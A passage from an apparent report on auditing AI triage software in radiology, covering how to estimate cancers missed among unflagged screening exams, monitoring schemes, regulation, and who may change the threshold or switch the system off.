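| Cancers in the sample | Chance | Estimated misses | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0 | 100% |
| One | 26% | 20 | 76% |
| Two or more | 4% | 40 or more | 61% or less |

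The estimated number of missed cancers averages 7 over many such audits, which is correct, but no single audit can produce that estimate. Most audits find no cancers, and a hospital could easily report this as proof of safety. But a sample with no cancers is compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 58 missed cancers, which would mean a sensitivity of only 52%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* reports the same problem in simulations, where the usual corrections fail when there are few false negatives.

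Radiologists would have to read about 3,000, or 43%, of the unflagged examinations to expect to find even three cancers. That would use up the same share of the reading time that the system had saved. A single programme sampling 5% a year would need more than eight years to reach that number. Twenty programmes of the same size, sampling at the same rate and using the same software version and threshold, would together expect to find seven cancers in one year. Pooling works only if they all use the same sampling rules and share results that may embarrass some of them.

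Published evaluations face the same limit. In *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings*, radiologists at a London hospital trust reviewed about 93 scans that the software had flagged for lung clots and 107 of the roughly 4,950 it had not flagged. To report results for all 5,042 scans, the researchers assumed that the unreviewed negatives were correct. Even if none of the 107 had shown a clot, more than 130 of the unreviewed scans could have shown one.

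### Looking where misses are likely

A hospital can find more missed cases with the same effort by sampling more heavily just below the threshold. Suppose the 1,000 highest-scoring unflagged examinations contain 5 of the 7 missed cancers. If radiologists read 300 of these and 48 of the other 5,958, they can expect to find about 1.5 cancers, compared with 0.35 if they sampled all the unflagged examinations at the same rate. To estimate the total number missed, each cancer found in the first group then counts as 3.3 and each in the second as 124. The low-scoring examinations still need a sample because some of the worst failures, such as a type of tumour the software has not learned to detect, will get a low score. The gain also depends on how well the score predicts the misses. In the simulations in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, shifting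 the sampling towards riskier patients was modestly more precise on average, but no better when the risk score did not predict the misses.

The auditors can overlook cancers too, especially if they know that all the examinations are unflagged. Mixing in flagged examinations and hiding the scores would reduce this risk. Adding a few known cancers, as Evans's team did in ordinary practice, would show how many the auditors miss. But the hospital chooses which cancers to add, so they can't show how often the system misses cancers in real patients.

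A screening programme can find missed cancers without extra reading by matching its unflagged examinations with a cancer registry and counting the women whose cancer appeared before the next screening round. This covers everyone, so it avoids the sampling problem, but the answer may take two years or more, by which time the vendor may have changed the software. The count also includes cancers that no radiologist could have seen, so radiologists have to review the old images, preferably without seeing the AI's marks, as they did for *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*. Few hospitals have an equivalent way to find missed brain bleeds or sepsis.

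The best time to audit what the software leaves unflagged is before launch. In silent running, the software scores every case but shows clinicians nothing, so they read all cases as they always have. A year of this in the example programme would reveal all 7 cancers that the radiologists find and the software leaves unflagged, with no additional reading. It would also provide local cases for choosing a threshold. However, silent running can't show how clinicians will behave once they see the output, and it delays the benefits of a good system by a year.

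Checks on subgroups need many more cases, since 7 missed cancers are too few to show whether the software misses more in one group of women than in another. The checks should cover clinical groups as well as race and sex. In the Kaiser audit, patients who had recently been in intensive care were under-triaged 37% more often, and those on high-risk medications 30% more often.

The hospital can detect other warning signs without confirmed diagnoses. Each month the example programme has about 833 examinations and should flag about 253, give or take 26. If flags fall to 200 after a scanner upgrade, something has probably changed, and the hospital can see the drop within weeks. It can measure the share of flags that clinicians override just as quickly, though a falling share is as ambiguous as it was for the lung-clot flags. A review of disagreements between the software and clinicians, like LungIMPACT's,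 can't find the cases that both got wrong.

### Monitoring schemes now in use

*From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* describes several programmes that the American College of Radiology runs for hospitals using AI. AI-LAB lets a hospital test models on its own images, Assess-AI monitors how products perform in practice, and ARCH-AI recognises centres that follow a quality framework for buying, using and monitoring AI. Some large hospitals monitor their own products. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report in *State of the AI* that the Mayo Clinic has released 17 of its own algorithms into radiology practice and has recently put more effort into monitoring them.

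Many hospitals monitor their AI less closely. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* found that ten of its participants were not yet monitoring AI, mostly because their projects were at an early stage. A common method among the others was to compare the AI's results with radiologists' reports. This takes little effort, but it can't check the unflagged cases under rule-out triage because radiologists don't report on them.

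*Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, which considers rule-out triage in the UK, suggests that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays the AI calls normal. It warns against depending on incident reports, because staff report few problems with medical devices. US and European rules depend considerably on such reports. In the United States, makers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but a hospital can't report a missed cancer it doesn't know about. Once its postponed duties apply, the EU's AI Act will also require makers of high-risk systems to collect performance data after sale, and users to monitor the systems. Neither the US nor the EU sets a minimum number of unflagged cases that someone must read.

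*Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* describes how one laboratory audits negative cases when it uses software to look for leukaemia cells that remain after treatment. Every month an expert rechecks 14 randomly chosen negative cases, or 84 of about 444 in half a year. The laboratory accepts at most one error among the 84, to be 95% confident that at least 95% of its negative results are right.

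The rule suits a laboratory where a fair share of patients have the disease, but not breast screening. Because cancer is rare in screening, a program that flagged nobody would pass a check of 84 examinations about 88% of the time. A screening audit has to set its limit on the number of missed cancers or on sensitivity.

### Who can change the threshold or switch the system off

Setting the threshold is a value judgement, so the maker shouldn't decide it alone. Radiologists shouldn't each have their own setting either, because the hospital then couldn't tell which threshold had produced a miss. A named senior clinician should be able to change the threshold and should answer to a group that includes the clinicians who read the cases, someone who understands the audit data, and patients. Managers should tell this group how much staff time is available, but they shouldn't be able to raise the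 threshold because of a staff shortage unless someone records how many more patients the system is likely to miss.

The maker should state which thresholds it has tested and announce every software update in advance, since an update can change the scores while the threshold stays the same. A hospital that wants a setting outside the tested range may need the maker's agreement or new regulatory approval. In the United States, the FDA can approve a plan for certain changes in advance, so the maker doesn't have to apply again for each one.

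Switching the system off should be easier than changing the threshold. Any senior clinician on duty should be able to switch it off immediately, but only the group should be able to turn it back on. The AI Act similarly requires that people overseeing a high-risk system can interrupt it, and that the organisations using it give those people the necessary training and authority.

The group should decide in advance how it will respond to an audit result. Finding one cancer in the 5% sample is a good reason to read another 1,000 unflagged examinations, but not to switch the system off, because about a quarter of audits would find one even if the system missed only 7 cancers a year. The additional 1,000 examinations should contain about one cancer if the system misses 7 a year and about four if it misses 30. Finding four would justify switching the system off while the hospital investigates.

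When a hospital switches off worklist prioritisation, its radiologists go back to reading scans in order of arrival. Switching off rule-out triage adds about 580 examinations a month to their reading in the example programme. A hospital that has cut the radiologists' posts can't read these, so any hospital using rule-out triage needs to keep enough staff, or a contract with another hospital, for as long as it uses the system.
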